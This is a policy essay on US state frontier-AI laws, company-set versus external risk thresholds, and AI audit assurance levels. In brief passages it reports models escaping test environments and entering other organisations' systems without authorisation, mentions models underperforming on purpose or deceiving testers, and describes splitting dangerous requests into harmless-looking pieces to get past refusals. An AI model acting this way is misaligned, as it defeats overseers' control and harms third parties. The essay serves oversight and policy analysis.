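New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected in an accompanying memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Illinois's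 SB 315 uses much of the same text and adds an audit requirement.

In all three states, the framework duty applies to a developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A smaller company with such a model has lighter duties, which are to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents, and not mislead people about catastrophic risk.

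The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics:

- bringing national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
- applying safeguards that depend on the results;
- reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
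- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to serious safety incidents;
- governing itself so that staff carry all this out;
- managing risks from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The laws also define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. This definition gives the severity needed for a risk threshold but not the likelihood, because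 the laws don't say how probable such an incident has to be before a company must act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Level of description | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how it "handles" each topic | How the company "approaches" each topic |
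| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The penalties are small for companies this large. One million dollars is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company required to have a framework. California's bill originally set a maximum of $10 million, which late amendments cut to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a customer or competitor who notices a broken promise can complain but can't enforce the promise.

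California also has limited ways to verify that companies follow their own frameworks. Without an auditor, the state depends on incident reports, confidential summaries from companies about the risks of using their models internally, and employees. SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the Attorney General that their company has violated the act, which would include breaking its own framework. That could work well for a flagrant breach, but it probably works less well for a half-hearted test, which nobody may think worth reporting.

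### What the Illinois auditor must judge

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move beyond documents that developers write themselves, towards independent verification. The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Anthropic and OpenAI both backed it (column in The Korea Times, 2026). Industry support may mean that companies think the audits are workable, or that they don't expect them to require much.

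The act, as enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, requires the auditor to judge whether the company complied with one section of the act, which includes whether it complied with its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate.

The text calls for an "audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers frameworks and transparency. DLA Piper (2026) reads the duty the same way. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection have their own sections, so they fall outside the required audit. Section 10 requires the company to publish a framework on the ten topics, report on new models when it releases them, and explain changes to the framework. It also requires the company to comply with the framework, so a company that breaks a promise in its framework breaches Section 10. Under a narrower test in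 a 2025 Illinois General Assembly bill, the auditor would have assessed whether the developer had complied with its own safety protocol.

Section 10 sets no standard for where a threshold should be. The invented company promised safeguards at a score of 50 percent. If 30 percent would have been prudent, an auditor could still find that the company had "substantially complied", because it set a threshold, described it and kept to it. Even the topic that mentions the "adequacy of mitigations" only requires the company to describe its own process for reviewing adequacy.

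The act lists only the minimum that the audit report must contain, so an auditor may say more. One required item is a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including whether the company has given real power to the senior staff responsible. An auditor could well conclude that a safety officer is a poor control if the sales department can overrule them. But these controls are for carrying out the framework, and the recommendations the act asks for also concern compliance.

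Section 10 also bans false statements, which may bring the auditor closer to assessing the risk itself. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Suppose a company announces that its safeguards keep the risk of a biological attack low, but its own tests suggest otherwise. An auditor checking compliance with Section 10 arguably has to report this, which would require judging the risk. Many auditors will probably prefer to avoid that judgment.

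The act also requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", without naming any. If the phrase includes assurance standards like ISAE 3000, an auditor would have to assess whether the company's thresholds are suitable criteria before relying on them. Criteria set by law are presumed suitable, but this law only requires the company to have thresholds and lets the company write them. Until regulators or courts settle the meaning, two competent auditors could disagree about whether they have to make that assessment.

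The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. But the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. An auditor who can't write down the results for each of 100 tasks will find it hard to recalculate anything from them. A critical report carries no penalty in itself, but the Attorney General receives a redacted copy and can sue over the breach it describes.

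A company can also satisfy the Illinois act by following federal rules that the state designates as equivalent, but only if those rules require comparable independent audits. The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026 could not qualify unless the federal government put it into a law, regulation or guidance document.

### Making self-assessment more reliable

An outside auditor who comes once a year will not see most decisions about models as the company makes them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine how a permanent internal team could check those decisions. Internal audit is standard in banks and listed companies, but the paper found little evidence that any form of assurance at AI developers covered the whole organisation or compliance with safety frameworks.

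Internal audit differs from ordinary self-assessment in its reporting line. A chief audit executive reports directly to the board or its audit committee, and the audit team is separate from the people who build models and the people who design the safeguards. The team's incentives should not depend on releasing models. In the example of the model that scored 44 against a threshold of 50, a tester who doubted the score might have to raise this with the manager in charge of the launch, whereas an internal auditor could take it to the board.

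Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope of an audit into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what a model can do, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them. This is the most direct check on the danger, but it needs scarce specialists and goes out of date quickly. At the system level, auditors examine the technology around the model, such as the protection of its weights and the monitoring of users. They can find out whether staff would notice a successful attempt to bypass the safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed.

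The governance level covers who may approve a release, who can stop one, and whether the company keeps its framework commitments. It is the cheapest to audit and changes the least, but it can give false comfort. The paper cites the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but had not fixed a known software flaw. An AI company that audits only governance could similarly have an orderly approval process that relies on weak tests.

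The company then has to decide who carries out the audits. Its own employees know the systems and can see sensitive material without sending it outside, but outsiders may regard an internal audit as "marking one's own homework". Employees may also audit controls they helped to design, which calls for a cooling-off period. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the company has to share more sensitive material with it. The paper's preferred compromise is an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The executive can keep the most sensitive evidence inside the company and give the specialists validated answers instead, although the specialists then depend on those answers being right.

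Auditors' access matters more in AI than in most industries. Gomez and colleagues use the same four tiers of evidence as Homewood and colleagues, and internal auditors can in principle get evidence from all four. A company can limit the security risk of access by giving different auditors different levels of it and restricting how long it lasts.

Internal auditors could also check a model before its release. The paper estimates that major models are released roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three releases. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance, but it could fit between two releases. More frequent audits would take time from the safety staff whose work they examine, so the paper recommends them mainly for the highest risks and after serious incidents.

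All this would make a company's account of itself more believable. It might also improve the thresholds, since an internal auditor can tell the board that a threshold is too high and show it the unpublished results. But the board can still keep the threshold, and it has the same commercial interest in the next release as the rest of the company.

### When the threshold is weak

None of the three laws stops a company from setting its thresholds very high. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards only once a model can plan and carry out a biological attack without human help. It publishes this threshold, tests every model against it, and releases, without the extra safeguards, a model that could help a determined student complete most of the steps in such an attack. The company has kept its promise, and an Illinois auditor could confirm that, which might make the framework look better than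 it is.

Supporters of self-written thresholds can reply that the weak threshold is at least public, so researchers and customers can criticise it. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing their frameworks an industry best practice, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough. A legal duty to publish makes it harder for the least open company to withhold its framework.

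The penalties may work against this, however, because a company that could face a $1 million penalty for breaking a commitment has a reason to make fewer commitments and word them loosely. It could arguably cover the topic of third parties by explaining that it seldom uses them. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" should help a little. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, according to Singer and colleagues.

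Publication also lets readers compare what each company protects against, because every large developer's framework must address the same ten topics. If four companies add safeguards when a model can help a novice and a fifth waits until it can help an expert, the fifth will have to explain why to customers and journalists. Illinois also calls for machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, which should make comparison easier.

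But comparing the companies' thresholds only shows which are stricter, and all five could be too weak. Comparison can also lower standards, since a company that learns it is the strictest may decide it is losing business for nothing. Frameworks that define acceptable risk by what competitors have released make this more likely.

Liability for false statements gives companies a reason not to exaggerate. A company with a weak threshold risks liability if it tells the public that its framework keeps catastrophic risk very low without reasonable grounds to think so. But this liability applies only to what a company says.

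A threshold is a promise about future conduct, so a company that sets a weak one and says little about the remaining risk is unlikely to break a rule that holds it to its own thresholds.

Other law may matter more. The three acts leave existing legal duties and remedies in place, so people harmed by a model could still try to sue for negligence. A published threshold far weaker than those of competitors might help their case, because it would show how much risk the company had decided to tolerate. But they could sue only after the harm, and the weak threshold would remain lawful under all three acts.

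### When the company moves the threshold

A company can also write a sensible threshold and then change it when a model gets close to it. Frameworks change often. Anthropic, for example, published four new versions of its framework between February and May 2026. All three laws let a company make material changes without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

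Suppose that on 1 March a company's staff find that an unreleased model will pass the threshold. The company raises the threshold on 3 March, releases the model on 10 March without new safeguards, and publishes the new framework on 31 March, within the 30-day deadline. It was complying with its framework on 10 March only if an unpublished version counts, which the laws don't specify. An Attorney General could argue that the published version still applied, but the company could avoid that argument by publishing the change on 3 March.

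Supporters favour self-written thresholds partly because companies can correct them quickly, so they have good reason to allow some changes. A threshold based on little evidence should change as the evidence improves. A law that froze every threshold would recreate the problem of early rules that lock in the wrong limits. It would also penalise companies that had started with cautious thresholds, and so encourage others to start with loose ones.

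The replies about weak thresholds are stronger here, because readers can compare the old text with the new one. In the example, the company would also have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by release day, so outsiders could see the test result next to the change. If the justification cited research that the company didn't have, it could be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. A frank justification, such as that competitors had already released similar models, would be legal. The Illinois auditor has to check that the company published a justification on time, but not that it was a good one.

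Legislators could answer much of this objection and still let companies choose their thresholds. They could require notice before a looser threshold takes effect, or keep the old threshold in force for any model the company has already begun testing. None of the three laws does either. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* may come closest, because it lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules to implement the act and consider further publication requirements, including a requirement that companies send it their frameworks. The office could perhaps use that power to ask for earlier notice of changes, but the act doesn't clearly let it set its own threshold.

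## The case for thresholds set from outside

Neither the three state laws nor the best-known voluntary frameworks limit how much risk a company may accept. An auditor could confirm that a company followed all of them and still not know whether it accepts one chance in a hundred of a catastrophe or one in a million. People who want thresholds set from outside think this is the main gap in AI auditing.

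### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

According to *Framing Risk*, an excerpt from NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, organisations can use the framework to prioritise risks, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

NIST says that how much risk is acceptable depends heavily on what the system is for. An error in drug dosing, for example, can do far more harm than an error in film recommendations. NIST adds that tolerances change as systems, policies and norms change, and that organisations differ in their priorities and resources. It tells organisations to follow any existing guidelines on risk tolerance from the law, their sector or their profession. If there are none, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

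These are good reasons for a guide meant for every organisation that builds or uses AI, but they seem weaker for catastrophes. The public bears the risk of an engineered pandemic whichever company's model helped to cause it, and the harm to victims doesn't depend on that company's priorities or resources.

In one passage that reads like a limit, NIST's framework says that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. But NIST doesn't say how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "present". Depending on how strictly they interpret the word, readers could conclude that every leading AI company should stop work or that none should.

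In its comments on NIST's draft, the civil liberties group ACLU (2022) asked NIST to address organisations' profit motive and the differences in risk tolerance across society. It also wanted the communities that AI affects to make decisions, rather than have the "consultative" role the draft gave them. NIST accepts in the final text that communities and policymakers can influence risk tolerance, but still leaves the organisation to define it.

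NIST is now revising the framework, but the changes it has described don't address risk tolerance. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revised version as forthcoming and quoted the instruction behind it, from the White House's AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August the agency released a draft guide to evaluating AI systems. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft gives organisations a structured way to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A common threshold would need more uniform tests.

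ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets the standard, but the company sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. The certificate shows that the company has such criteria and a process for applying them.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies would define these thresholds themselves, with input from trusted actors that could include their home governments, and would explain how they had chosen them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) examined five companies' frameworks and found little explicit justification for the thresholds.

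The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more demanding. Its safety chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the US state laws. Signing is voluntary, but the Code sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code also complies with the act. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

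A company that signs has to assess at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each one, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It estimates the probability and severity of harm, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and states what would invalidate the justification.

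But the company still decides what counts as acceptable, as CSET points out. CSET defends this arrangement by arguing that the company must set its criteria in advance and so cannot adjust its tolerance when a release is close. That seems too strong. The Code allows a company to update its framework "as appropriate" if it records how and why, and sends the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore raise a tier three weeks before a release and meet both deadlines, although it would have to explain to the AI Office why the looser framework was still "state-of-the-art".

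The Code also requires companies to review at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. Adequacy and compliance reviews cover the same two questions, but here the company assesses itself. CSET notes that companies have to publish summaries only if a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Publication was supposed to let outsiders shame a company with weak thresholds, but these limits give them much less information for doing so.

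### Opposite verdicts on the same risk

Suppose two companies each run a 1 in 5,000 chance per year that one of their models contributes to an attack that kills more than a thousand people. The lax company's framework allows a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the strict company's allows 1 in 100,000. An auditor who measures each company against its own framework passes the lax company, whose risk is a fifth of its limit, and fails the strict company, whose risk is 20 times its limit.

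The strict company can pass the audit by making its models 20 times safer or just by raising its own limit. If it cuts its risk tenfold, to 1 in 50,000, it still fails because that is twice its limit, even though it now poses a tenth of the risk of the company that passed.

An external limit of 1 in 10,000 would give different results:

| Company | Yearly risk | Own limit | Result against own limit | Result against an external limit of 1 in 10,000 |
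|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Pass | Fail |
| Strict, before the improvement | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Fail | Fail |
| Strict, after the improvement | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Fail | Pass |

The central argument for outside thresholds is that companies with the same risk get the same result, and a company can change its result only by changing its risk. This argument holds even if companies act in good faith, since the lax company may sincerely believe that 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable figure.

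A supporter of company-set thresholds could answer that a careful customer would look at the limit as well as the verdict, see that the strict company failed a much harder test, and perhaps prefer it for that reason. But this works only if the frameworks state comparable limits and the customer takes the trouble to compare them. A regulator who can punish companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones will still act against the strict company.

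An external limit doesn't fully remove the problem either. If the law continues to punish a company for breaking its own stricter promise, the safest course is to promise exactly the external minimum. Legislators could attach penalties only to the external limit and have auditors report on stricter promises without any penalty. Companies would then lose nothing by promising more, but their promises would also be worth less. I'd expect most legislators to accept that trade, since

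 a minimum that binds every company does more for the public than promises that only the most careful companies would make.

The risks also add up across companies. If ten companies each have an independent 1 in 5,000 chance a year of contributing to such an attack, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 500 a year, or 2 percent over a decade. Each company can honestly report that its own risk is small. Only someone outside the companies can set a limit on the total and divide it among them.

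### How company thresholds compare with risk standards

Real frameworks rarely contain probabilities like these, so an auditor usually cannot tell which company is lax. Ziosi and colleagues show why by comparing the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000, which covers risk in general, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. The comparison is qualitative and does not score the companies.

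Under the standards, an organisation decides how to define and measure likelihood and consequences, and how to combine them into a level of risk. It then compares its findings with its criteria. The companies' frameworks mostly describe a capability that would be dangerous and the safeguards it would require, but they often don't specify how likely or how severe harm would be at that point. Ziosi and colleagues also found it unclear how companies get from test results to an estimate of real-world risk, or how they combine the results of several methods.

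Thresholds are hard to compare even within one company. For example, CBRN-4 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and AI R&D-4 (for AI that automates AI research) share a number but don't necessarily mark equal levels of risk. Comparing companies is harder still, because some have a single threshold for each kind of harm and others have several. Anthropic was among the most explicit about where its thresholds came from. It modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. This explains why they are arranged in levels, but not how much risk remains at each one.

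In its framework, OpenAI considers marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline, and other companies seem to do the same without saying so. If the baseline includes competitors' models, small additions can accumulate. For example, if ten companies in turn release a model that adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each can fairly call its own addition small, but together they add about 1 in 1,000.

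The standards would improve how companies reason about risk more than they would determine how much risk is acceptable. They describe what an organisation should consider when it sets its criteria, but a company could consider all of it and still choose a threshold of 1 in 1,000. An auditor could at least check that the company had stated a likelihood and a severity and given reasons for both, and readers could then see which company was more lenient.

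The frameworks also have useful features that the general standards lack or rarely include, such as quick tests that trigger deeper ones and stress-testing by outsiders. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the frameworks with the standards.

Assessments that CSET cited in July 2025 found that almost no companies had defined acceptable levels of risk. In one review, fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A company that doesn't do this testing would have trouble applying any threshold, whether the company or an outside body set it.

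### What an external standard would need

An external standard would have to start with the acceptable risk of each harm. For example, a legislature might accept, from all AI companies combined, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than a thousand people and would have failed without AI. If five companies shared that risk equally, each would be allowed a 1 in 50,000 chance per year.

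The standard's writers then have to turn that share into a limit for a model. Suppose 200 people a year would seriously try to use one company's models for such an attack. To keep the company within its share, the chance that a model turns any one attempt from a failure into a success must be no more than 1 in 10 million. If safeguards block 99 percent of the attempts, only two people get any help, and the limit for each rises to 1 in 100,000. A tenfold safety margin lowers that limit to 1 in a million.

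The writers would still have to choose a test score to stand in for that one-in-a-million chance. This is probably the weakest step, and some people doubt that anyone can do it yet. But a company that disagrees with the standard could at least say which figure it disputes. If it thinks only 20 people a year would try, for example, it could present evidence about the number of attackers. Nobody can dispute a promise about "meaningful uplift" in this way, because it contains no figure.

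The standard would also need a common test protocol, so that every company would apply the same rule to a disputed score like the invented model's 44.

The safety margin has to cover what the test misses. The European Commission's Code lists the main possibilities: capabilities that improve after the test, elicitation that was too weak, and safeguards that users get around. A standard could quantify these. If outside teams typically scored nine points higher than developers did, a margin of less than nine points on a developer's own test would be hard to defend.

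Models change after release, so the standard should say when a company has to test again. The Code lets companies choose their own trigger points and suggests basing them on time, computing power used in training, or changes in who can use the model and what it can do. A common standard could require a new test whenever a company trains a model further or connects it to new tools, and at least every six months.

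A standards body needs rules for changing a threshold as much as a company does, because it could come under pressure to loosen one just as an important model was about to miss it. The rules should include, for example, a notice period and a freeze on changes for models already in testing. They should also specify who can change a threshold and what evidence they need.

Finally, companies would have to report their results, including the margin and how hard the testers tried, and failures would have to have consequences. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wanted measurement standards, ways to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear division of responsibilities.

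### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

The most prominent recent proposal came from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, a company that such a standard would bind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) calls for a US standards body, patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for the most capable models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes FINRA as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

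The body would first choose benchmarks to decide which models count as "Frontier-class". Developers of these models would voluntarily share them for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the US market. Less capable models, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

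At first the body would consult developers when writing its tests. Later it would write them independently and keep them secret, so that companies could not train their models to do well on them. Industry would probably pay most of the cost. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

This covers parts of an external standard that the Code leaves to companies, and the Code covers parts that Hassabis leaves open:

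| Part of the standard | EU Code of Practice | Body proposed by Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for each harm | The company sets and justifies it | Not specified |
| Test protocol | The company chooses state-of-the-art methods | The body writes it |
| Safety margin | The company sets it, allowing for listed uncertainties | Not specified |
| Retesting | At trigger points the company chooses, with a full assessment before release | Review before release, with later work on critical vulnerabilities |
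| Changes | The company updates its framework, logs the reasons and notifies the AI Office | The body updates its tests, perhaps every quarter |
| Reporting | A report to the AI Office before release | Developers encouraged to publish technical details |

Neither of them sets a risk tolerance. Hassabis writes that models would have to pass tests, but he doesn't give a pass mark or say how much harm it should prevent. The body would presumably have to decide this, and its choice would matter more than most of what the proposal specifies. A test that every model passes would let companies advertise their approval without changing anything.

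### Whether the numbers would be arbitrary

Any tolerance will look arbitrary, since nobody can show that 1 in 10,000 is right and 1 in 9,000 is wrong. Other industries have set numbers anyway. As Ziosi and colleagues note, aviation limits failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous operation. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at exactly that limit would have such a failure about once in 20 years.

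A regulator can also tie a limit to risks that people already live with, so that they can understand the limit even if they disagree with it. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of prompt death that an average person living near the plant faces from other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, the limit is 5 in 10 million.

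But copying the nuclear goal into AI would be a mistake. A reactor mainly endangers the people near it, while an engineered pathogen could reach everyone. If each of 340 million Americans had a 5 in 10 million chance of being killed each year, the expected toll would be 170 deaths a year. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 1.7 million people has the same expected toll. Many people who would accept the first risk would refuse the second, so an AI standard would need separate limits for very large events.

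A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written that level down, and NIST's advice to define a "reasonable" tolerance leaves the company to choose it. A stronger objection to numerical limits is that a precise number can give false confidence. If the estimates behind it could be wrong by a factor of 100, a company that reports a risk of 1 in 20,000 against a limit of 1 in 10,000 has given little evidence that it meets the limit. The Code allows companies to use qualitative estimates such as "moderate" or "critical", which imply less precision but are easier to interpret loosely.

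### Standards that go out of date

Formal standards change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and Ziosi and colleagues found that AI risk standards were not written for the most capable models or updated fast enough for them. A test that told dangerous models from harmless ones in early 2025 would probably be useless now, because nearly every new model would pass it.

This objection is serious when a statute sets a test score, but less so when it sets a tolerance for harm. The number of deaths the public will accept doesn't change when a new model comes out. The aviation limit was already in use in the 1980s, and engineers have changed how they design and test aircraft many times since. Legislators could set the tolerance and leave a technical body to update the tests and scores.

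If the tests change every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, a pass in March and a pass in June may not reflect the same standard. The body could keep some old tasks in each new test and check that models which passed before get similar results. It would also need to publish its reasons whenever a new test was easier, since outsiders could not inspect the secret tasks.

The EU Code shows that a detailed text does not have to take years. Its chairs write on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they finished it nine months after the Commission appointed them. The AI Act lets companies rely on the Code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Companies that meet a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the parts of the act it covers. Such a standard could set a tolerance, or it could leave that to the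 company, as the Code does.

### Standards written by the industry

Most people who know enough to write good thresholds work for AI companies or did until recently, so an external standard could reflect what the companies already do. What happened to Hassabis's proposal gives this objection some support.

The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft praised his proposal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September, OpenAI was saying publicly that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support in the administration, and the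 plan for federal oversight stalled.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies hoped to launch their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

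Writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the authority would also work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. That could make the commitments easier to audit without making them stricter. The authority would decide which models need evaluation, and its planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round. Some people in the industry worried that it would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers, who might have little say in its standards.

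It would also lack oversight by a government agency, the feature of FINRA that most directly answers this objection. An auditor might hesitate to rely on its thresholds, because a new body founded by three of the audited companies would first have to earn recognition as an expert body under ISAE 3000.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 governments accept AI executives' offer of a shared role in setting standards, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. Company engineers could then explain what a test score means, while people who don't profit from the next release decide how much risk it may carry.

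Appointing independent authors does not guarantee an external threshold. The Commission chose independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, but the final text lets companies set their own risk tolerance. An industry body could help even with a mediocre threshold, because a single limit would stop any one company from gaining an advantage by setting a weaker one. However, the companies could agree on a weak limit, and under the current plan no government body would have to approve it.

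## The case for standards that bind the auditor

A strict threshold does little good if the auditor passes companies that miss it. Some people therefore think that AI auditing most urgently needs standards for auditors, on who may do the work, who pays for it, and how much the auditor can see. On this view, whether thresholds are set by companies or externally matters less than whether people can trust the audit report.

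Brundage and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument for AI. Some contributors to their paper work at organisations that might be hired for such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in a large auditing market. The best evidence for the argument comes from outside the AI industry, from pollution auditors in India.

### Why audit the whole company

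Most outside testing of AI has looked at one model at a time. An auditor can assess that model correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one.

The first is to audit the most visible model. A company also has research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who finds the public chatbot well controlled has learned little about these other systems.

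An audit report can also become outdated if the company changes the setup afterward. Even without changing the model, the company can loosen a filter, change the instructions the model receives, or connect it to a new tool.

Auditors can also check each part separately and miss how the parts combine. A model might refuse a dangerous request in one conversation but help when the request is split into harmless-looking pieces across several. The same mistake can lead auditors to overestimate risk, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk when good controls are in place.

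Finally, an auditor may test the safeguards on a company's public service but miss that its model weights are poorly protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards.

Incidents in 2026 support this wider view. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. An auditor who examined only released products would have had no reason to check those environments.

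Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine evidence about governance, computing hardware, and models and the software around them. Hardware matters partly because records of its use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Evidence about governance helps the auditor judge how far to believe a document by showing who wrote it and what they stood to gain from it.

Nobody has a standard method for combining all this evidence into one conclusion about a company. The paper calls for research on an "organizational safety and security case", a structured argument covering the whole company. Until such a method exists, two auditors could weigh the same evidence quite differently.

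### The four AI Assurance Levels

Few audits will cover everything, so readers need to know how much confidence each one deserves. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are a proposed scale for rating that confidence. At higher levels, the auditor has more access, spends more time on the audit and accepts fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
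|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on the safeguards; interviews with key staff | Possible already, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records; safety cases; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive attacks on the safeguards; checking whether a model underperforms on purpose; matching the audited model to the one in use | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
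| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; relevant internal messages; authority to examine any decision | Continuous automated monitoring; study of the models' inner workings; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company; facilities and staff at short notice | Checks on the hardware itself; several independent audit teams; surprise inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

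At AAL-1 the auditor mostly believes what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, and glaring gaps between a policy and the company's documents, but may miss abilities that need sophisticated elicitation and systems the company hasn't mentioned. In the hypothetical case of the model that scored 44 against a threshold of 50, an AAL-1 auditor could easily get 44 again.

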